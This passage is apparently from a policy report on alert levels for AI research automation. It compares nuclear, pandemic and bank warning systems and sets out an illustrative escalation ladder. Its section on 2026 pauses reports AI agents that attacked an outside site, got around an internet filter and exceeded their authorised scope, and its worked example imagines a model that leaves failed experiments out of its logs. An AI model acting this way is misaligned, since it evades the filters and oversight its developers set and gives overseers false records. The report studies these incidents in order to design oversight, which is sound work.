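ARI would keep its filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Developers would publish summaries covering only safety, testing and oversight, and the government would publish a combined report each year. Companies would probably be more candid in private, but the public might not learn for months that officials had received a warning and ignored it.

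IFP generally prefers public disclosure, so that outside researchers can check the trends, though it would keep some breakthroughs secret. It argues that leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in research automation outweighs the commercial concerns. But it would leave publishing automation figures voluntary and reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because the company with the most alarming figures could withhold them. ARI's mandatory filing is therefore the better basis for a trigger.

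Limiting who sees a notice reduces leaks but can also keep it from the people who need it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could send the most dangerous details to only some agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, must restrict summaries on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), state officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That permission also covers employee reports but does not mention the summaries on internal use, so the documents most likely to discuss research automation have no stated route to the federal government.

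Sharing a warning about a biological danger with rival developers could help them protect their own models, but sharing news that one company had doubled its research pace might make the others speed up. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing names from reports that go to other developers, but admit that readers may guess the source. Readers often would, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

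Companies may also fear that a notice will be used against them in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for those that report, and warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage thorough testing. ARI would penalise knowingly false filings and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure by itself. Filing would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused.

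Whistleblowers matter most when a company sends no notice or a misleading one. SB 53 protects certain employees who go to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. An employee who knew only that the company had concealed a doubling in its research pace might not qualify. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Removing contractors matters because outside testers often work under contract.

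O'Brien and colleagues want a dedicated whistleblower unit staffed by AI experts, because existing government hotlines generally lack that expertise. The unit would need time to screen out mistaken or malicious reports, and each extra reporting channel increases the risk that secrets could leak. A mandatory filing would make the unit's work easier, because an employee would only have to prove that the company had knowingly given the government a false number, not that faster research was dangerous.

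## How nuclear, pandemic and financial alert systems are graded

After a government is notified of an event, officials still have to decide how serious it is and how to respond. Nuclear regulators, health officials and bank supervisors have used graded warnings for decades. Their systems differ in what they measure, who declares the level and whether the level obliges anyone to act. All have sometimes produced late warnings, often for reasons that could also affect a trigger for automated AI research.

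### Emergency classes at US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts emergencies at US reactors into four classes. The table follows the definitions in NRC's *Emergency Classification*.

| Class | Condition of the plant | What a declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety could decline, or there are signs of a security threat | Plant staff get ready and start handling information systematically |
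| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities receive current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Major failures of functions that protect the public have happened or are likely | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
| General Emergency | Substantial damage to the reactor core has happened or is close, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Protective actions for the public begin, as planned in advance |

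Staff at each plant decide which class applies using the plant's emergency action levels, which are readings or events chosen beforehand, such as a certain pressure in the containment building around the reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* requires the company to agree the first set with state and local authorities, obtain the NRC's approval and review the levels with those authorities every year. The company declares the emergency itself, as a frontier developer does with its own milestones, but it applies levels that outsiders have approved.

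Staff at a nuclear plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of seeing that the plant has exceeded an action level, and to notify state and local governments within another 15. The public warning system should then reach people within about ten miles in roughly 15 more minutes. Sirens could sound about 45 minutes after the first clear sign of trouble, plus the time officials take to decide whether to sound them.

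The NRC explains that the plant contacts states and counties directly because they may have to act immediately. The company must then notify the NRC within an hour of the declaration, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. For an Alert or anything worse, it must also turn on a data link from the plant within that hour. It must immediately report any change of class and any plant behaviour it does not understand.

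The company may not treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the problem and avoiding a declaration. It may delay the declaration if staff are doing something more urgent to protect the public, as long as the authorities still have a chance to act. An AI law could borrow the first rule, so that a developer could not avoid reporting by bringing a figure back below a milestone during the reporting period.

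The 15-minute limit became law only after nonbinding methods had failed. The NRC reminded plants in 1985 to declare emergencies promptly, told its inspectors in 1995 that 15 minutes was a reasonable goal, and later used that goal in a voluntary performance indicator. According to the Federal Register (2011), the NRC still found 13 real events between 2000 and 2009 in which a plant had declared an emergency late or not at all. Scores for classifying emergencies in drills remained high. The real events were in the two lowest emergency classes and did not require action to protect the public, but the NRC concluded that plants could fail in the same way during a more dangerous accident.

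The drills had also become predictable. In almost every one, the plant moved through the emergency classes in order, and staff could not stop the accident before it released radiation. The release came after staff declared a General Emergency and ended before the exercise did. The NRC feared that staff were learning to expect a sequence that a real accident would probably not follow. Its 2011 rule therefore required more varied exercises, including simulated armed attacks.

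False alarms at the lowest level cause little disruption because an Unusual Event mostly puts people on standby. The NRC counted seven at power reactors in 2020, two of which would probably not have required a declaration under newer guidance. No US plant has declared a General Emergency, the highest level, since the NRC created the classes after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* by NEI, the industry's trade body. Only drills have therefore tested the most important step of the system.

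Nuclear plant operators must also estimate how long an evacuation would take. An NRC study found that staying indoors can be safer than evacuating immediately if evacuation would take more than a few hours. Operators must therefore update their estimate whenever population growth lengthens the evacuation time by 25% or 30 minutes, whichever is less.

### The International Nuclear Event Scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7. Countries use it voluntarily to explain to the public how serious an event was, and it is not meant to be a basis for emergency response. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The INES Scale* warns that the ratings come after the event and leave out factors such as weather, population density and the ability to evacuate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not require US plants to use the scale, and a separate treaty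 covers early notification of nuclear accidents between governments.

A tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. On 18 March, Japanese authorities provisionally rated the damage at three of its reactors separately, each at level 5. On 12 April they combined the three into one event and raised the rating to level 7, the highest, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributed the change to new data on the radiation already released, rather than to any change at the plant.

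Japan ordered evacuations before the level 7 rating. Tying evacuation to that rating would have meant waiting 32 days. In the first two days, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. On 11 April it announced evacuations further out, in places where people could receive more than 20 millisieverts of radiation in a year.

The measurement behind the rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) was fairly robust. Japan's nuclear regulator estimated the release by analysing the state of the reactors, while a separate safety commission worked backwards from radiation readings. METI's *INES Rating on the Events* (2011) gives their results as the equivalent of 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, or 7% and 12% of the release from Chernobyl. The second figure is 1.7 times the first, but both gave a rating of level 7,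 which starts at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels.

### International health emergencies

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set out when a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak. Governments must report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses this list as a model for AI triggers that would fire before anyone is harmed.

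For other outbreaks, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The country has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to send the notice. WHO can also ask a government about an outbreak it has heard of from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

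WHO's director-general decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general can overrule the advisory committee, as Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did in July 2022 when he declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

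A WHO emergency declaration requires governments to do very little. WHO issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers, but countries can ignore them, and they lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. The declaration mainly brings attention, money and political pressure.

WHO has been slow to use even this limited power. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. Internal emails that AP published in 2015 showed WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June. Officials had worried about angering the affected countries, damaging their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. Later in 2015, an independent panel criticised the delay and suggested adding an intermediate level, so that WHO could raise the alarm without declaring a full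 emergency.

The delay over COVID-19 was shorter, but the virus was spreading much faster. WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January, could not agree and recommended waiting. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. In the week before the declaration, confirmed cases worldwide rose from under 600 to more than 7,800, partly because testing had expanded.

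An independent panel found in 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency by 22 January 2020. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments did little even after the declaration. An earlier declaration might have achieved less than the case numbers suggest, since it still would not have required anyone to act.

Critics have also accused WHO of overreacting. In June 2009 it declared an influenza pandemic, the top level of a separate scale that measured how widely a virus had spread but not how severe it was. The declaration brought some governments' vaccine contracts into effect, and the virus proved milder than many had feared.

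Amendments adopted in 2024 added a second tier, the "pandemic emergency". It covers an infectious disease that already meets the test for an international emergency and also:

- has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
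- requires faster, fairer and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society.

WHO can declare the new tier before the worst has happened because the definition includes the words "at high risk". Countries placed the tier above the existing emergency, although the 2015 panel had wanted one below it. It therefore gives WHO a stronger term for a severe pandemic but does not make the first declaration easier. The amendments took effect in September 2025 without the United States, which had rejected them two months earlier.

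### US banks that run short of capital

US law requires bank regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Congress created this system, called prompt corrective action, in 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open while their losses grew.

Regulators grade a bank by its capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund lose anything. They compare it with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. They use several ratios, and the worst one decides the bank's category. This table shows the ratio for total capital, except in the last row.

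| Category | Capital ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to under 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | The regulator must take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
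| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | The regulator must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has $9 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. If it writes off $2 of loans, it has $7 of capital and $98 of assets, a ratio of 7.1%. It is now undercapitalised, and its regulator must restrict it even if the regulator believes the managers' promises of recovery.

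The financial crisis of 2008 was the system's first severe test. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process for low capital and then failed cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' size, those losses were similar to the ones from failed banks that had never entered the process. These figures leave out banks that raised capital in time because of the rules, so they probably understate the benefit. Most of the regulators and experts the auditors consulted still thought the system was useful, for example because it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

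The auditors blamed much of the failure on the use of capital as the measure. A bank's capital falls only when it recognises its losses, which can be long after it made the bad loans. Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, still counted as well capitalised when regulators closed it in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank did too, until depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. The auditors recommended adding earlier signs of trouble, such as poor earnings or too many loans to one industry.

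A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to adjust the number. In May 2008, IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, received $18 million from its parent company. Its regulator let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank above the 10% line on paper. IndyMac failed in July, and the Treasury Department's inspector general later exposed the backdating. Inspectors general must examine any bank failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund and explain what the regulator did, which makes such favours more likely to be discovered.

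### The countercyclical buffer

Prompt corrective action deals with one weak bank at a time. The countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee of bank supervisors introduced in 2010, responds to a lending boom across a whole country. Banks build up extra capital during the boom so that they can absorb losses and keep lending if a bust follows.

The main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's private debt as a share of GDP and the long-run trend of that share. The buffer guide is zero for a gap of 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

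buffer guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

Suppose private debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, which is halfway between 2 and 10, so the guide is 2.5% × 4/8 = 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra $1.25 billion of capital. If it fell short, it would face limits on dividends and bonuses. Banks usually have up to a year to meet an increase, but a cut can take effect immediately.

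The guide does not bind the national authority, which may set a different buffer. In early 2020 the guide for the UK was at zero because private debt was far below its trend, but the UK's buffer was 1% and due to reach 2% that December. The Bank of England cut the buffer to zero on 11 March, as COVID-19 hit the economy. If it had followed the guide, there would have been no buffer to cut. But discretion also lets an authority leave the buffer unused, and by the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had never set the US buffer above zero.

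The formula is a poor signal that a crisis has begun. Suppose debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 148%, so the gap is 2 points and the buffer guide is zero. If GDP then falls by 5% in a recession, the same debt becomes 158% of GDP. The gap rises to almost 10 points and the guide to almost 2.5%, although nobody has borrowed more. If authorities followed the guide, banks would have to add capital when they should be drawing on the capital they have. The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities to use other indicators when deciding whether to release the buffer.

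A long enough boom also pulls the trend up, which narrows the gap while debt keeps growing. Comparing each year's AI progress with the year before has the same flaw.

### Automatic action, late measures and reluctance to declare

Automatic action helps when officials see a danger but hesitate. WHO's delays would have been harder to justify if a fixed number of cases in a fixed number of countries had required at least a provisional alert. But an automatic rule doesn't help if its measure misses the danger. Washington Mutual never triggered prompt corrective action because its capital ratio never fell below a threshold.

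The 90-day rule for failing banks is a useful compromise because the regulator must act by default but can choose another course if it documents why that would work better. A similar rule for AI research could start an inspection automatically when a milestone is reached, unless a named official refused in writing. Later reviewers would then know who had stopped the inspection and why. The case for an automatic response is weaker when a false alarm would do more harm.

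Reactors have better early indicators than banks do. A plant's action levels must include conditions inside the plant as well as radiation readings, so staff can declare an emergency before any radiation escapes. Waiting for a bank's losses to reduce its capital is more like waiting for radiation to reach the plant's fence. For AI research, the closest equivalent to readings inside the plant is logs of what AI systems do within a company. The abilities of the company's released models are a later indicator.

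Reluctance to declare is harder to fix, because the person who raises the alarm often suffers for it immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and goes to others. WHO feared offending governments, and IndyMac's regulator helped it avoid a lower category. Deadlines help, but the NRC's experience suggests that they must be legal requirements. A low first level also helps, because declaring an Unusual Event does not commit anyone to an evacuation. WHO had no such level, so it could only declare a full emergency or no emergency at all.

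Conditions for lowering an alert need separate thought, because an indicator that is reliable for raising an alert can be misleading for lowering it, as the countercyclical capital buffer shows. The pace of AI research can mislead in a similar way if it slows because a company has delayed training for safety.

### Where the analogy breaks

All of these systems rest on repeated experience. Over 400 US banks failed between 2008 and 2011. The Basel Committee could choose its thresholds of 2 and 10 points by checking which gaps had come before past banking crises, and could estimate how often those thresholds would give a false alarm or miss a crisis. No intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can do the same for one. A threshold such as a doubled pace of progress may be sensible, but there are no past cases for estimating how often a doubling leads to an explosion or how much warning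 it would give.

The older systems also have measures that people largely agree on, whereas AI research has no agreed unit of progress or baseline. Accounting rules leave room for manipulation, as IndyMac showed, but they at least define capital. The two estimates of Fukushima's release differed by a factor of 1.7, but the difference did not affect the rating. METR's and Anthropic's estimates of the pace of AI research were much closer, yet they left it unclear whether a trigger set at a doubling would have been met.

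A reactor design also behaves in much the same way from year to year, so an action level can stay useful for decades. Even so, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules in July, including emergency planning tailored to each design, and its chairman said the old rules had "not kept pace with new technologies". AI research changes much faster, as Anthropic's repeated revisions of its threshold suggest.

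Nuclear planners know how to respond to an alarm because distance and shelter reduce exposure to radiation. Governments have no similarly proven way to protect people from an intelligence explosion. A 15-minute notification deadline makes sense when it starts an evacuation that people have practised, but a fast notice about AI would be worth little if officials had no response ready.

The procedures therefore transfer to AI better than the thresholds do. Disease control may be the closest precedent, because its rules also cover new diseases. COVID-19 was not on the list of diseases that always require a notice, so it fell under the four questions. An AI law could use a similar test alongside its fixed milestones. The questions could be whether progress has sped up unexpectedly, whether AI is a plausible cause, whether people are losing the ability to check the work, and whether other developers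 could soon reach the same point. Two yes answers would require a notice. This would catch some developments that the milestones don't cover, but only if companies and officials answer the questions honestly and in time.

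## What governments would do at each level of alert

An escalation ladder for the automation of AI research would set out in advance what a government does at each level of alert. For every level it needs five things:

- an entry condition that officials can check;
- a default action, which starts unless someone with the authority to block it does so;
- a named person or office that answers for the decision;
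- an expiry date, so that a restriction ends if nobody can justify renewing it;
- a way down, meaning the conditions under which a company returns to a lower level early.

An expiry date protects companies from a restriction that officials have forgotten about. Having a way to lower the alert level also gives a company a reason to fix the problem quickly, because fixing it ends the restriction.

### Why reporting should start long before stopping

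Governments should require a company to report at a level well below the one at which they would stop its work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues for such a buffer. The buffer's size should depend on how wrong the measurements could be and how long officials need to act.

Suppose a government wants to be able to stop a company's riskiest work before its research reaches three times the old pace. The top of METR's range for Anthropic was about 1.5 times its central estimate, so a measured pace of *R* could mean a true pace of 1.5*R*. Suppose also that the true pace rises by 0.1 of the old rate each month, and that inspectors and officials need three months to act. The report then has to arrive while

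1.5R + 0.3 ≤ 3

which means at a measured pace of 1.8 or less. If the government needs six months, the reporting level falls to 1.6.

False alarms also do far less harm at the lowest level of alert, because a mistaken report wastes some staff time, whereas a mistaken stop could waste months of research. And a company has less reason to hide its figures if it expects a report to lead only to an inspection rather than an immediate shutdown.

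### Safeguards with a deadline

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards for two thresholds. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities and the Shanghai AI Lab.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and checks that they are safe, even if AI does much of that work. The company should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

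AI agents reach the second threshold when they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By this point, companies should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also be able to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing the software.

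Anthropic may already be close to the first threshold. If AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as METR guessed, giving up AI would cut the 1.9-fold pace by about 38% (0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 1.9). The loss could be larger, because AI was already helping somewhat in the baseline period. Laying off half the staff would probably cut the pace by less than half, because research also needs computing power. This comparison is very rough, but it suggests the first two safeguards are due now.

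Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They think most of the safeguards take over two years to prepare, so a company that waited until it reached a threshold to begin work would be two years late. Each alert level therefore needs a list of what must already be in place, as well as a list of what to start.

### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

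In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. The letter did not define pacing, and IFP has tried to give a workable definition. Under IFP's definition, the government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move researchers and computing power out of that kind of research.

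The freed resources could go to serving customers and building new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. For example, a company that uses 40% of its computing power for automated research might halve that share after crossing a threshold, and use the freed 20% to run models for hospitals and test its safeguards. IFP points out that AI could still improve much faster than today under such a system, and that people might benefit sooner from existing models.

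The weak point is the labelling of safety research, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a company under pressure would call that work safety research. Inspectors could check how much computing power a project used, but they would need to understand the project to judge its purpose. IFP also leaves the thresholds to later analysis.

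### Amodei's waiting period and power to block

Dario Amodei's proposal combines a standing speed limit with a conditional power to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a link between how capable a model may be and how good its safeguards are.

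The first three would give a government information and some control over individual models. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The authorities could block a release or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports.

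Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is apt because a fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. The table shows how many days each new model generation would take a company if it made no progress during the wait.

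| Without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |

A 60-day wait makes a 180-day cycle a third longer, but it triples a 30-day cycle. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. A developer could also get around the rule by using an unfinished version of the new model for research, or by releasing a stream of small updates and claiming that none was significantly more capable than the last. A law would have to define when training ends and how large an improvement counts as significant.

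The essay's fifth principle supplies the response for the highest level of alert. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities passed certain thresholds without an equivalent improvement in safeguards. This sets a much lower bar than Anthropic's draft bill, which would require officials to show that a catastrophe threatened. Under the essay's principle, it could be enough to show that safeguards had fallen behind.

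Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the first three principles but doubts they would have much effect, because a company could write a risk report that technically complies with the law but reveals little. He also thinks embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, because protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and awkward. If inspectors cannot see enough, officials will have little basis for using the stronger powers.

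### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below combines these proposals. No government or company has proposed it in this form, and the numbers are only examples. "Pace" means the speed of a company's AI progress compared with a baseline fixed in advance.

| Level | Entry condition | Default action | Who decides | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The company trains frontier models | The company reports every quarter and logs how AI agents use computing power | The legislature, in the law itself | Two years |
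| Inspect | The company cannot rule out a doubled pace | Inspectors arrive within 14 days and see unredacted data. New models wait 14 days before working on their successors | The head of CAISSI | Six months |
| Slow | The pace has more likely than not doubled, and people are checking less of the AI's work | New models wait 60 days, or up to 90 if tests find problems. The company moves computing power out of its riskiest automated research | The commerce secretary, with advice from an expert committee | 90 days |
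| Stop | The pace has more likely than not tripled and safeguards have fallen behind, or AI agents have started a major training run without authorisation | The company halts specified training runs and internal uses | The president, subject to review by a court | 30 days |

At the Inspect and Slow levels, the default action would start automatically unless the named official refused in writing. Stop would need a signed decision, because a false alarm at that level would do the most harm. Every compulsory step would need a basis in law.

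Suppose a company reports in March that its pace is 1.6 times the baseline, with a range of 1.3 to 2.4. The range includes 2, so Inspect begins. The inspectors find that staff now check 2% of the changes that AI makes to the company's training code, down from 10% six months earlier. By the end of May, the best estimate of the pace is 2.1. Both conditions for Slow are now met, so it takes effect on 1 June, the day the company finishes training a new model.

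The new model is barred from working on its successors until 31 July. In July, testers discover that it sometimes leaves failed experiments out of its logs, so CAISSI extends the wait to 90 days. Engineers from the paused projects repair the logging system. By 30 August, the model passes a new round of tests and staff are again checking 10% of the changes. The Slow level expires and the company returns to Inspect, although its pace is still 2.1. The step down depends on safeguards rather than pace because the wait itself might have lowered the pace without making anything safer.

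Because Slow requires both conditions, the company would have stayed at Inspect if the best estimate in May had been 1.9, even though its staff had almost stopped checking the AI's work. Letting either condition trigger Slow would fix that, but it would also slow a company progressing at a normal pace whenever its code reviews slipped. A better rule might set a separate minimum for human checking at every level.

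The other flaw is that a rival could keep going. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day restriction on one could hand the lead to a company that checked its AI's work even less. IFP warns against policies that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. The simplest remedy is to apply the waiting period to every frontier developer once any of them reaches Slow, but to order only the company with the problem to halt particular work.

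### What companies paused in 2026

AI companies have already applied several of these steps to themselves. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The paused training, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

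A wider pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

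Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer. It later moved the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, harder to steal. The company may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. This delay is closer to what an alert ladder would require, because no incident prompted it. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

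The company is also trying a shorter version of Amodei's waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, except for safety, security and alignment work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

Anthropic is also doing on a small scale what IFP recommends. Dozens of technical employees have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and over 100 more are due to follow, according to the Greek news site Infocom. The company reports that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

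These cases show that a developer can halt a type of training within days and restart it weeks later. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after its first pause, so a short interruption need not prevent a company from releasing its next product. But security failures prompted OpenAI's pauses, and a government's system of alert levels would also have to work when research was accelerating and nothing had visibly gone wrong.

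Outsiders also have little means of checking a restriction. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the delay, and that it decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, so the delay was not new in November. The company's liability for its prospectus makes the delay more credible, but a government could not rely on such a document to verify a restriction.

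Rivals may not slow down either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, which would require the other leading companies to take part and a credible way to prove that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. Anthropic later chose to delay alone, which is some evidence against that view, although six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with a long pause.

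### Whether to wait for a trigger

Some people want limits now, whatever the indicators show. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) gives the position of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. It calls on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has urged the same. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

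The best argument for acting now is that a trigger may fire too late. Anthropic may have met its own threshold almost four months before it said so, and many safeguards take years to build. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near a cliff, where slowing down a little is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that, once self-improvement took off, AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would total only 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes would total 12 to 18 months, enough time to pass a law but perhaps not to solve a hard research problem.

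Limits imposed now would also face the problem of measurement. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a law would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from ordinary programming. Officials would also have to decide when the research had made self-improvement safe, which would be as hard to certify as a doubled pace. Unlike a trigger, which lets companies continue until someone shows that there is a danger, such a limit would make them wait until someone shows that the work is safe.

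IFP argues for a conditional approach. It finds fairly good evidence that automation is increasing, but much weaker evidence on how much progress will accelerate and how dangerous that would be. In August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. IFP therefore recommends preparations that would be useful even if the danger never came, such as better security and more expertise in government. Fist and Khan of IFP call these "low-regret" actions in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

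A threshold could also help people who disagree about the future make a deal. Someone who thinks AI will never fully automate research gives up little by accepting restrictions that apply only if it does. But the deal lasts only if both sides can later agree on whether a company has crossed the threshold. Restrictions are also easier to promise than to impose on a company whose products millions of people have come to rely on.

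The Trump administration opposes slowing down at all. Infocom reports that the president has warned that strict rules could hold back American progress, and has argued for lighter ones because China might catch up. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, which suggests slow officials and long queues. Amodei replied to critics that he wanted rules that dealt with specific risks and left room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

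The strength of the argument about China depends on the size of the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 90-day wait delayed US companies by the full 90 days and China did not slow down, it would use up between a quarter and half of that lead, and repeated waits could eliminate it. The actual loss would be smaller because older models would keep working during each wait. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to make the lead last longer. But he cannot guarantee that they would, and he rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

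Other critics distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the rules to protect incumbents, because only companies with many lawyers could satisfy them. Expiry dates, court review and published reasons would reduce the risk of abuse. Exempting companies that don't train frontier models would help smaller firms, but not a newcomer trying to train one.

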